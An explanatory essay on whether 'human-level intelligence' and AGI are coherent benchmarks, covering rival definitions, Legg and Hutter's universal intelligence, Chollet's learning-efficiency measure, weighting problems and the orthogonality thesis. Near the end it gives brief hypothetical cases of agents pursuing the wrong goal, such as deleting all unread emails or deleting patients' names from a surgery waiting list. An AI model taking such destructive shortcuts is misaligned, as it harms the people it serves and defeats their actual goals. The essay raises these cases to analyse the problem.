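# Is "human-level intelligence" a coherent benchmark for AI?

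## What the phrase means and what is in dispute

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), human-level intelligence means performance that matches people's across the range of cognitive tasks. A closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Companies build their missions around these milestones and forecasters predict when they will be reached, but they usually don't specify which people, which tasks, or what cost they have in mind. Current AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so researchers disagree about whether "human-level" describes a point that an AI system can reach or pass.

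In September 2026 two of the industry's best-known executives suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

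The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and the field has no generally accepted test. In March, Huang had described AGI on a podcast as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that definition in September, as Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "blurry" and said that OpenAI had once expected it to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise. He now thought that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra, or the next.

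It is hard to know what would count against a claim like that. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, one researcher told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI, arguing that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge it by. But without such a definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

### Where the terms come from

In 1950, Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines are intelligent was too ill-defined to answer, so he replaced it with a test. A machine passes if a person who converses with it cannot tell it from a human being. The Turing test therefore measures how closely a machine resembles people in conversation. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept it as a measure of some aspects of intelligence but reject it as a test for AGI.

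Later proposals judged machines by the tasks they could do rather than by conversation. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites his forecast along with the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

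The term AGI was coined twice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces its first use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. In 2001, Ben Goertzel asked friends to suggest a title less controversial than "Real AI" for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and admits that he did not much love the phrase. The word "general" particularly bothered him, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

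The book described AGI, without mentioning humans, as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter reintroduced the comparison with humans, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one of OpenAI's definitions but not the other. An AI that did most paid office work more cheaply and reliably than people, but was poor at everything else, would meet the charter's standard but have a weak claim to being generally smarter.

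### Different meanings of "human-level"

Most obviously, the phrase leaves open whether a system must match the average person, a trained expert or the best human alive. In chess these levels are so far apart that a program can beat nearly everyone and still lose badly to Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it no longer takes particular skill to write a program much stronger than Carlsen.

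Researchers try to settle the matter with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Even with that baseline, "human-level" could describe a system that beats the median on every mental faculty, and so matches at least half the sample, or one at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which matches almost anyone in it. Many studies choose their baseline less carefully. As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes, researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or their own collaborators, and the verdict on a machine then depends partly on who took the test.

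Even when a definition specifies which people AI is to be compared with, the standard can shift. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) chose "a well-educated adult". Roytburg illustrated that standard with a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The list includes laughing at the right moments in a film, which nearly every adult can do, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any can, however well educated.

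Definitions also differ on whether AI must be able to do every task or only most tasks. Two reporters who covered the Astra launch on the same day gave OpenAI's definition of AGI differently. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter's "most economically valuable work", while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased it as "all economically valuable work". This slip makes the standard much stricter, because under "all" a single job that AI cannot do is enough to keep AGI from arriving. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of waiters. If a few diners still prefer human waiters, AI cannot fully compete for the job, but this hardly matters to what people want to know about AI.

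On the stricter reading, "human-level" means at least as good as a person at each mental skill. AI Impacts also points out that the first system to qualify would then look "very super-human", because skills do not improve in step and the others will be far ahead by the time the weakest one catches up. Loosening the requirement to "competitive with a human" avoids this result but includes too much. A laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for an assistant, but nobody thinks the microscope has human-level intelligence.

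The meaning of "human-level" also depends on cost. AI Impacts distinguishes human-level *at any cost* from human-level *at human cost*. A system that cost ten billion dollars a year to run and could do everything a person can do would be human-level in the any-cost sense. To be human-level at human cost, it would have to be as cheap as the person and usable in the same situations. The any-cost sense is relevant to how people will react to such a machine and whether it might acquire resources by illicit means, while the human-cost sense is relevant to jobs and economic growth. A company could therefore truthfully announce human-level AI in the any-cost sense even if employers had no reason to replace workers with it.

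The definitions so far fill these blanks in very different ways:

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | the human brain | almost any operation that needs human intelligence | none |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | "humans" | most economically valuable work | none |
| Surveys of AI experts, 2016 and 2022, as quoted by AI Impacts | human workers | every task, leaving aside any advantage of simply being human | cheaper than the worker |
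| *A Definition of AGI*, 2025 | a well-educated adult | cognitive tasks | none |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | adults with upper secondary education | ten cognitive faculties | none |
| Huang, March 2026 | nobody | creating a $1 billion company | none |

People also confuse "human-level" with "human-like". A dishwasher cleans plates as well as a person does, but in a very different way. Similarly, AI Impacts does not require an AI to be indistinguishable from a human to count as human-level. Turing's test, by contrast, measures likeness, so a machine could fail it by answering too fast or knowing too much.

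Level is also distinct from generality, which is the breadth of what a system can do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* uses pocket calculators as an example of superhuman but narrow machines, and describes the first large language models (AI systems trained to predict text) as barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mainly about breadth, told Musser that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading, a standard today's machines do not meet. Because the two men apply different standards, they can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

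Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from such gaps that "human-level" cannot define anything. He argues that without a reference person, an agreed set of tasks and a fixed budget of resources, it is only "a sociological comparison". This seems right as a criticism of the bare phrase. It applies less to a claim that specifies these three things, such as "above the median of this sample on these tasks at this price", which is either true or false. The harder problem is that different people can have good reasons to specify them differently, and can then get different answers about the same machine.

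### Models, agents and profiles

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces output. If someone asks a model for a lentil soup recipe, it writes the recipe and stops. An *agent* is a model set up to carry out a task through a series of actions, usually with tools. In OpenAI's launch video, Astra booked a tennis court. That is a job for an agent because it requires finding a free hour, filling in a form and checking that the booking went through.

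The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For the tennis court, it might supply control of a web browser, a saved note that the user never plays before six, and an instruction to ask before paying. Harnesses complicate any comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting a model with what it does inside a good harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use. A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

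A *capability profile* lists a system's score on each ability instead of combining the scores into one number. The *floor* of the profile is the level of the weakest ability. On the strict reading of "human-level", a system must equal people at everything, so whether it qualifies depends only on its floor.

*Jaggedness* is the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from people's. The image comes from the phrase "jagged frontier", which *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) credits to Dell'Acqua and colleagues. For example, an assistant might be able to explain the tax rules of thirty countries but forget overnight what its user told it. People's abilities are uneven too, and many good physicists speak poor French. But a person who knew thirty tax codes would not forget a conversation overnight, so experience with people doesn't prepare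 us for this weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the type of failure as well as the number of failures, because people's intuitions about how competence carries over from one task to the next go badly wrong when applied to AI.

### Three questions

**Is there one scale?** Calling one system more intelligent than another overall requires a single measure on which to rank them. There is some basis for such a measure among people, because those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor that accounts for this tendency *g*. Whether anything similar holds for machines is partly an empirical question and partly a theoretical one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a co-author of Goldfeder's paper, denies that general intelligence exists and considers human intelligence highly specialised. Demis Hassabis,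 who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis considers a brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that with real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

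**Is "human-level" a usable mark on the scale?** Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, "human-level" might not be a good mark on it. People might be spread too widely along the scale, or a system with uneven abilities might pass them on one ability in 2020 and on another in 2030, so there would be no single date when it reached human level. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". An arbitrary point can be useful, as sea level is for measuring mountains, but only if everyone agrees where it is. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) doubts that human-level intelligence is such a point, calling it "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

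**Does a system's place on the scale show how well it reaches goals, or knows them?** Knowledge and skill may not be enough to get things done. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that preceded Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it succeeded, but that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". One chore proves little, but it illustrates what a test score can leave out. Researchers use *goal-directedness* to mean the extent to which a system uses its abilities to reach a given goal.

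A system might also be very effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Its *assigned goal* is what someone told or trained it to achieve, and its *pursued goal* is what its behaviour tends to bring about. For example, an agent told to tidy an inbox might delete every unread message because that leaves the inbox empty, even if it knows more about email than its owner does. Burnell and colleagues include planning in their profiles, under executive functions, but they treat a system's tendencies, including how willing it is to take risks and how far it shares human values, as a separate matter that the profiles do not measure.

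## Theory: whether general intelligence can be put on one scale

Shane Legg, who had supplied the name AGI, and the theorist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would fit a person, a dog and a chess program equally well. IQ could not do this because it only measures how someone compares with other people. Machines have no stable population to compare with, because some outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average changes as the technology improves. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) therefore looked for an absolute number that did not depend on how any other agent performed.

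### A score across every environment

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to what the agent does, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter used rewards, as animal trainers use food, because nobody can explain a task to a rat or to an arbitrary machine.

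To find an agent's universal intelligence, take the reward it can expect in each environment, multiply by a weight for that environment, and add up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
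- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. They justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and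 gives 58.

The measure ranks simple machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among countless others. A learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off after which observations would score higher. A longer memory raises that learner's score, and so does looking two steps ahead instead of one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on K, which no program can compute in general.

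No one knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in very simple environments but declined to guess about complex ones, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. They wondered whether people might score lower than some learning programs. So even a researcher who fully accepted this scale would need experiments to find "human-level" on it. The scale also does not determine which goals a system will adopt, since the environment supplies the rewards. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

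### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The complexity of an environment, K, depends on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters when only measuring complexity. A translator program of fixed length converts one language into the other, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits. In the weights, however, that constant becomes a multiplier, so a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

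Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. It proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings the agent's score as close as you like to the maximum. It also proved that some reference machine pushes AIXI's score almost to zero while other agents score almost 1.

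To prove the result about AIXI, we can suppose that its first action is to turn left. We can then construct an environment that never rewards an agent that turns left first, and gives the full reward to any agent that does something else. If we choose a reference machine that puts 99% of the total weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

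A similar method can reverse almost any single comparison. If two agents ever respond differently to the same history, someone can describe an environment that recreates that history, rewards one response and punishes the other. The designer of a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight can choose which agent ranks higher.

Such a machine resembles an exam in which one question carries 99% of the marks. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their own proofs unnatural, and their theorems don't show that two people with sensible reference machines would disagree about Deep Blue. But excluding the rigged machines requires a rule for which machines are natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation into some trusted machine doesn't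 solve this, because someone must still choose the trusted machine.

Others doubt that simplicity is the right basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the more practical worry that agents with a good deal of built-in knowledge about Earth will do better on Earth than AIXI, which starts with none. Passengers should not want AIXI to drive their car, and they have no reason to care that Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

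### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known objection to universal scales. According to their no-free-lunch theorems, any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

For example, a predictor might see two binary digits and have to guess the third. The rule "same as the last digit" is right on four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the rule "opposite of the last digit" is right on the other four. Every other rule also gets four. If digits tend to repeat, the first rule is better than the second, but nobody can know this without some idea of which sequences occur.

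The theorems therefore rule out only a ranking that makes no assumptions about which problems matter. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it gives environments unequal weights. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the tasks our universe presents are not an even sample of all possible problems, since its physical laws make it a specialised environment. A machine could beat every person at every task that people care about without contradicting the theorems. It would do worse on other conceivable problems, but most of those have no pattern to find and never come up.

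Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition that covers everything computable. In their restatement, an agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it works only if tasks have nothing in common. Learning to read makes someone better prepared for law, medicine and cookery, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. In any case, universal intelligence doesn't require strong performance everywhere, since it is a score and an agent can have a low one.

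### Intelligence as efficient learning

An agent's universal intelligence score depends only on its performance, however it achieves it. Legg and Hutter accepted that an impossibly large look-up table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked across enough environments. Chollet rejects this. He regards skill as the product of intelligence, and points out that developers can increase skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

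Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new task differed from what it had practised. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \mathrm{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

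- T is a task, and the *scope* is the set of tasks under consideration.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p is the probability of that curriculum.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest adequate solution that remains to be worked out, given what the system started with and the simplest solution to its training examples.
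- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system received during training.

Suppose two systems both have priors of 0.1 and learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Each system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. They end up equally skilled, but the first scores twice as high because it needed less experience.

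The two definitions can give the same machine opposite ratings. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can come as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for enough early steps in a table and doing anything afterwards. That agent would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because it has the solutions from the start and almost nothing left to work out.

Chollet limits the scope to tasks like those people face. He argues that efficiency has to be measured over some range of tasks, that the value of one range over another is subjective, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range researchers can currently approach and assess meaningfully. He calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary, and so disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one. He would still call a machine more intelligent than people if it learned the same tasks more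 efficiently or learned a wider range of tasks.

For Chollet, a fair comparison of intelligence requires that both systems can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent one is whichever needs less experience to reach that level. Comparing the highest skill each one reaches does not, in his view, compare their intelligence, so a machine could outperform people at every task and still fall short of human-level intelligence because it needed far more practice.

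Chollet proposes tests that assume only what people seem to know from birth, so that test-takers start with similar knowledge. This includes knowing that objects persist and that agents have goals, as well as small numbers and basic geometry. He built the ARC puzzles this way. ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra's score depended so heavily on its harness, is a later version. If a harness contains knowledge about the puzzles, that knowledge would count as a prior in Chollet's formula and lower the score.

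This definition accounts for efficient learning, which test scores miss, but it doesn't provide a neutral scale either. Someone must choose the scope and the values ω, and the formula relies on the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chollet himself offers the definition as a useful guide for research and says that many others may be valid.

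### The ordering problem

Both formulas combine performance on many tasks into one number, so both need weights. A small example shows how much can depend on them. Suppose that researchers measure three abilities on a common scale, set so that people score 50 on each:

| | Knowledge | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 95 | 40 | 30 |
| System B | 60 | 55 | 45 |

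System A resembles an encyclopedia with poor judgement. System B is a little better than people at two things and a little worse at the third. Three reasonable ways of combining the scores give three different rankings:

| Method | People | A | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 55 | 53.3 | A, B, people |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 50 | 47 | 52 | B, people, A |
| Floor (lowest score) | 50 | 30 | 45 | people, B, A |

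Equal weights depend on how the tester divides up the abilities, so they aren't a neutral choice. Suppose the tester splits learning into "learning from examples" and "learning from instructions", and A, B and people each score the same on both halves as they did on the original test. There are now four abilities, each with a weight of a quarter, so learning counts for half the total. A drops to 48.75 and B to 51.25, and the ranking changes from A, B, people to B, people, A, even though the machines are the same and the weights are still equal.

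With weights of 0.30 for knowledge, 0.05 for planning and 0.65 for learning, all three totals are exactly 50. Small changes to these weights can then produce any of the six possible rankings.

This happens because each of the three is worse than each of the others on at least one ability. A leads on knowledge, B on planning and people on learning, so a tester can put any of them first by giving enough weight to the ability it leads on. Leike and Hutter prove that the same is true of all agents if the list of tasks includes every computable environment. For any two agents, some environment gives the first a high reward and the second a low one, so no agent can match another everywhere and beat it somewhere. A longer list of tasks therefore makes agents harder to rank, which is a good reason to limit the list as Chollet does.

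Some statements hold under every weighting. The most obvious are about a single ability. For example, A scores higher than B on knowledge, and people score higher than either on learning. Now suppose a System C scores 70, 65 and 55. It beats both people and B on every ability, so it also beats them on every weighted average and on the floor. It doesn't beat A on every weighted average, because someone who cared only about knowledge would still prefer A.

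Whatever the weights, B's total lies between 45 and 60, which is close to human level, while A's can be anywhere from 30 to 95. "B is roughly human-level" is therefore a much safer claim than "A is above human level", even though A has the higher average.

Evaluators can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. A leads B by 35 points on knowledge and trails by 15 on both planning and learning, so A ranks above B exactly when knowledge gets more than 30% of the weight. Anyone who gives knowledge more than a third of the weight gets the order A, B, people, however they divide the rest. The disagreement is then about the specific question of how much knowledge matters for the purpose at hand.

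This problem is milder among people, because the general factor means that different weightings mostly rank them similarly. Whether the same is true of AI systems is a statistical question.

### AGI as a relative term

Majumdar takes this dependence on weights as proof that "AGI" means nothing without further specification, just as "to the left of" means nothing until someone says of what. A system counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. To show that the distribution matters, he considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can qualify as AGI if only the first task comes up, but it fails if only the second does.

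A system could avoid this by passing under every distribution, but it would then have to reach the passing score on every task. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's worst average over all distributions equals its score on its weakest task. In the example, that score is 30 for A, 45 for B and 50 for people. People would not do well by this standard if the list were long. Majumdar points out that they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines.

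He concludes that predicting a date for AGI without a task distribution is a "category error". This is too strong, because his own framework allows a claim to cover a whole class of distributions, as long as the speaker says which. If a system were ahead of people under every weighting that anyone seriously proposed, as System C is, then "it has passed human level" would be true and would have become true at some time. His argument does show that the same claim doesn't work for a system like A, which is ahead under some serious weightings and behind under others.

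Some of his other theorems prove less than he says. He claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail 5% of its tasks, the proof moves more than 5% of the weight onto a task the system cannot do, which unsurprisingly pushes its failure rate over the limit. His proof that universal robustness is impossible works only if the definition allows no failures at all.

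Majumdar also argues that no program can inspect the code of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether a program ever prints the number 7. Programmers still learn a good deal from testing software. The theorem is a reason to be wary of certificates that a system is AGI, but it doesn't show a problem specific to the idea of AGI.

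### The claim that people are not general

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that if AGI means intelligence as general as ours, the concept is mistaken because human intelligence isn't general. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. People then mistake the range of things they are good at for the whole range of what a mind could do.

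Chollet gives more precise evidence for the same view. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, a problem that resembles finding one's way on foot, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest route. They are good at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and can hardly do them at all in four. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person tends to be good at running, swimming and climbing, so it makes sense to speak of fitness in general, but that fitness does not extend to every environment, such as the surface of Venus, where nobody would survive.

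The evidence that human intelligence is specialised is convincing as far as it goes. Demis Hassabis's reply to LeCun concerns what a brain could learn in principle, whereas Chollet's examples concern what people can actually do. But it doesn't follow that "human-level" is a bad benchmark. Chollet and LeCun agree that human intelligence is specialised but disagree about whether to use it as a benchmark. Chollet concludes that researchers should measure machines against people, because every measure needs a definite range of tasks and the human range is the one we understand. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues conclude that researchers should stop doing so, because the human range leaves out much that would be useful.

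They judge rival definitions by whether the goal is feasible, the definition is consistent and progress can be assessed. They fault Legg and Hutter's definition on feasibility and the OpenAI charter's on assessment, since testers would have to cover an ever-growing list of jobs. Most of the others, including Chollet's and the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, fail on consistency because they use the word "general" for something limited to people. This is an objection to the name, so anyone can answer it by dropping "general" and speaking of matching people at the tasks people do.

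Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry.

This target has the advantages of counting learning, as Chollet's does, and including valuable tasks that no human can do. But it still has the ordering problem. Suppose one system learns to fold proteins in a day and to fold laundry in a month, and another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone must decide how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues call this the task's "utility" but admit that they have not defined it. Their definition also depends on a comparison with humans, but they don't specify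 which humans.

### Whether vagueness is a serious fault

A defender of "human-level" can accept much of this and reply that the term is vague, which is a lesser fault than incoherence. "The largest whole number" is incoherent because nothing could fit the description. "Bald" is vague because no exact hair count marks the border, but the word is still useful, since some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. "Human-level" has clear cases too. A pocket calculator falls short of it, and a machine that beat the best person at every task would exceed it.

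In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made this point by comparing progress in AI with driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area's borders are vague, but its direction is clear from far away. A driver in Chicago should head west whether or not Santa Cruz counts as part of it.

Comparing AI systems with people works well when the systems are far below human level. Suppose an early system scores 20, 10 and 5 on the three abilities, all well below the human scores. It is below people however the abilities are weighted, and an improvement in any of them brings it closer. Researchers in this situation could work toward human-level AI for years without needing to define it.

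"Human-level intelligence" works less well as a benchmark when a system is close to it. A system like A is 45 points above people on knowledge and 20 points below them on learning. People who disagree about whether A has reached human level disagree about which abilities count most. Agreeing on a more exact threshold would settle the matter if the term were only vague, but it would not settle this disagreement.

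The vagueness of "human-level" begins to matter when a system first passes people on one ability. Before then, every weighting of abilities puts the system below people. Afterwards, some weighting puts it ahead, and the verdict depends on the weights until the system has passed people on every ability. This period would be short if the system's abilities improved in step, but it could last for decades if they were very uneven. A jaggedness index, which measures this unevenness, gives some idea of how long the period might last.

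Strictly speaking, whether machines have reached human level has depended on how abilities are weighted since the first mechanical calculators, because someone could put all the weight on arithmetic. Nobody would, so the more useful question is when weightings that people seriously defend begin to lead to different answers. The arguments over Astra in September 2026 suggest that they now do.

How much this matters depends on how the verdict will be used. A law or contract that takes effect when AI reaches human level needs a date, and two honest people who weight abilities differently may name dates many years apart. An employer choosing between A and B for a job that is mostly planning can compare their planning scores, 40 for A and 55 for B, without deciding whether either is human-level.

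## Theory: whether great ability implies getting goals right

An employer who picks System B for its planning score learns how well it plans, but not what goals it will pursue. This is easy to overlook because people use "superhuman" for several different abilities and switch between them without noticing.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A system may know more than any person. It may perform better than people on tasks where someone else has picked the problem and decided what counts as solving it. Or it may be more effective, meaning better at bringing about whatever outcome it aims for.

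Suppose a company wants to sell a hospital an AI agent to manage its waiting list for surgery. The company says the agent knows more medicine than any doctor, so it will sort referrals and book operating theatres better than the clerks do. The company argues that patients will therefore have their operations sooner, so the hospital can safely leave the list to the agent.

The steps of this pitch don't follow from one another. Knowing medicine doesn't make anyone good at booking operating theatres. And even if the agent beats the clerks at every task, patients may not have their operations sooner. Suppose that 20 tasks lie between a referral and an operation, and that all of them must go right. If the agent gets each task right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, only 36% of patients get through without an error (0.95²⁰). A clerk who gets only 90% of tasks right at first, but catches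 and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, ends up with 99% done correctly, and 82% of patients get through.

The last step of the pitch is the inference that a very effective agent will have the right goal. But such an agent could shorten the list overnight by deleting names. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence likewise measures how well an agent achieves goals, not whether anyone would want them achieved.

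### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced and defended the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

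He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He argues that searching for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so getting better at it doesn't change the goal. A satnav, for example, can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver intends to rob.

Bostrom adds some qualifications. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also need to connect a goal to how it makes decisions before it counts as having that goal.

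People often object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and then want to do it. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

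He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers such a preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

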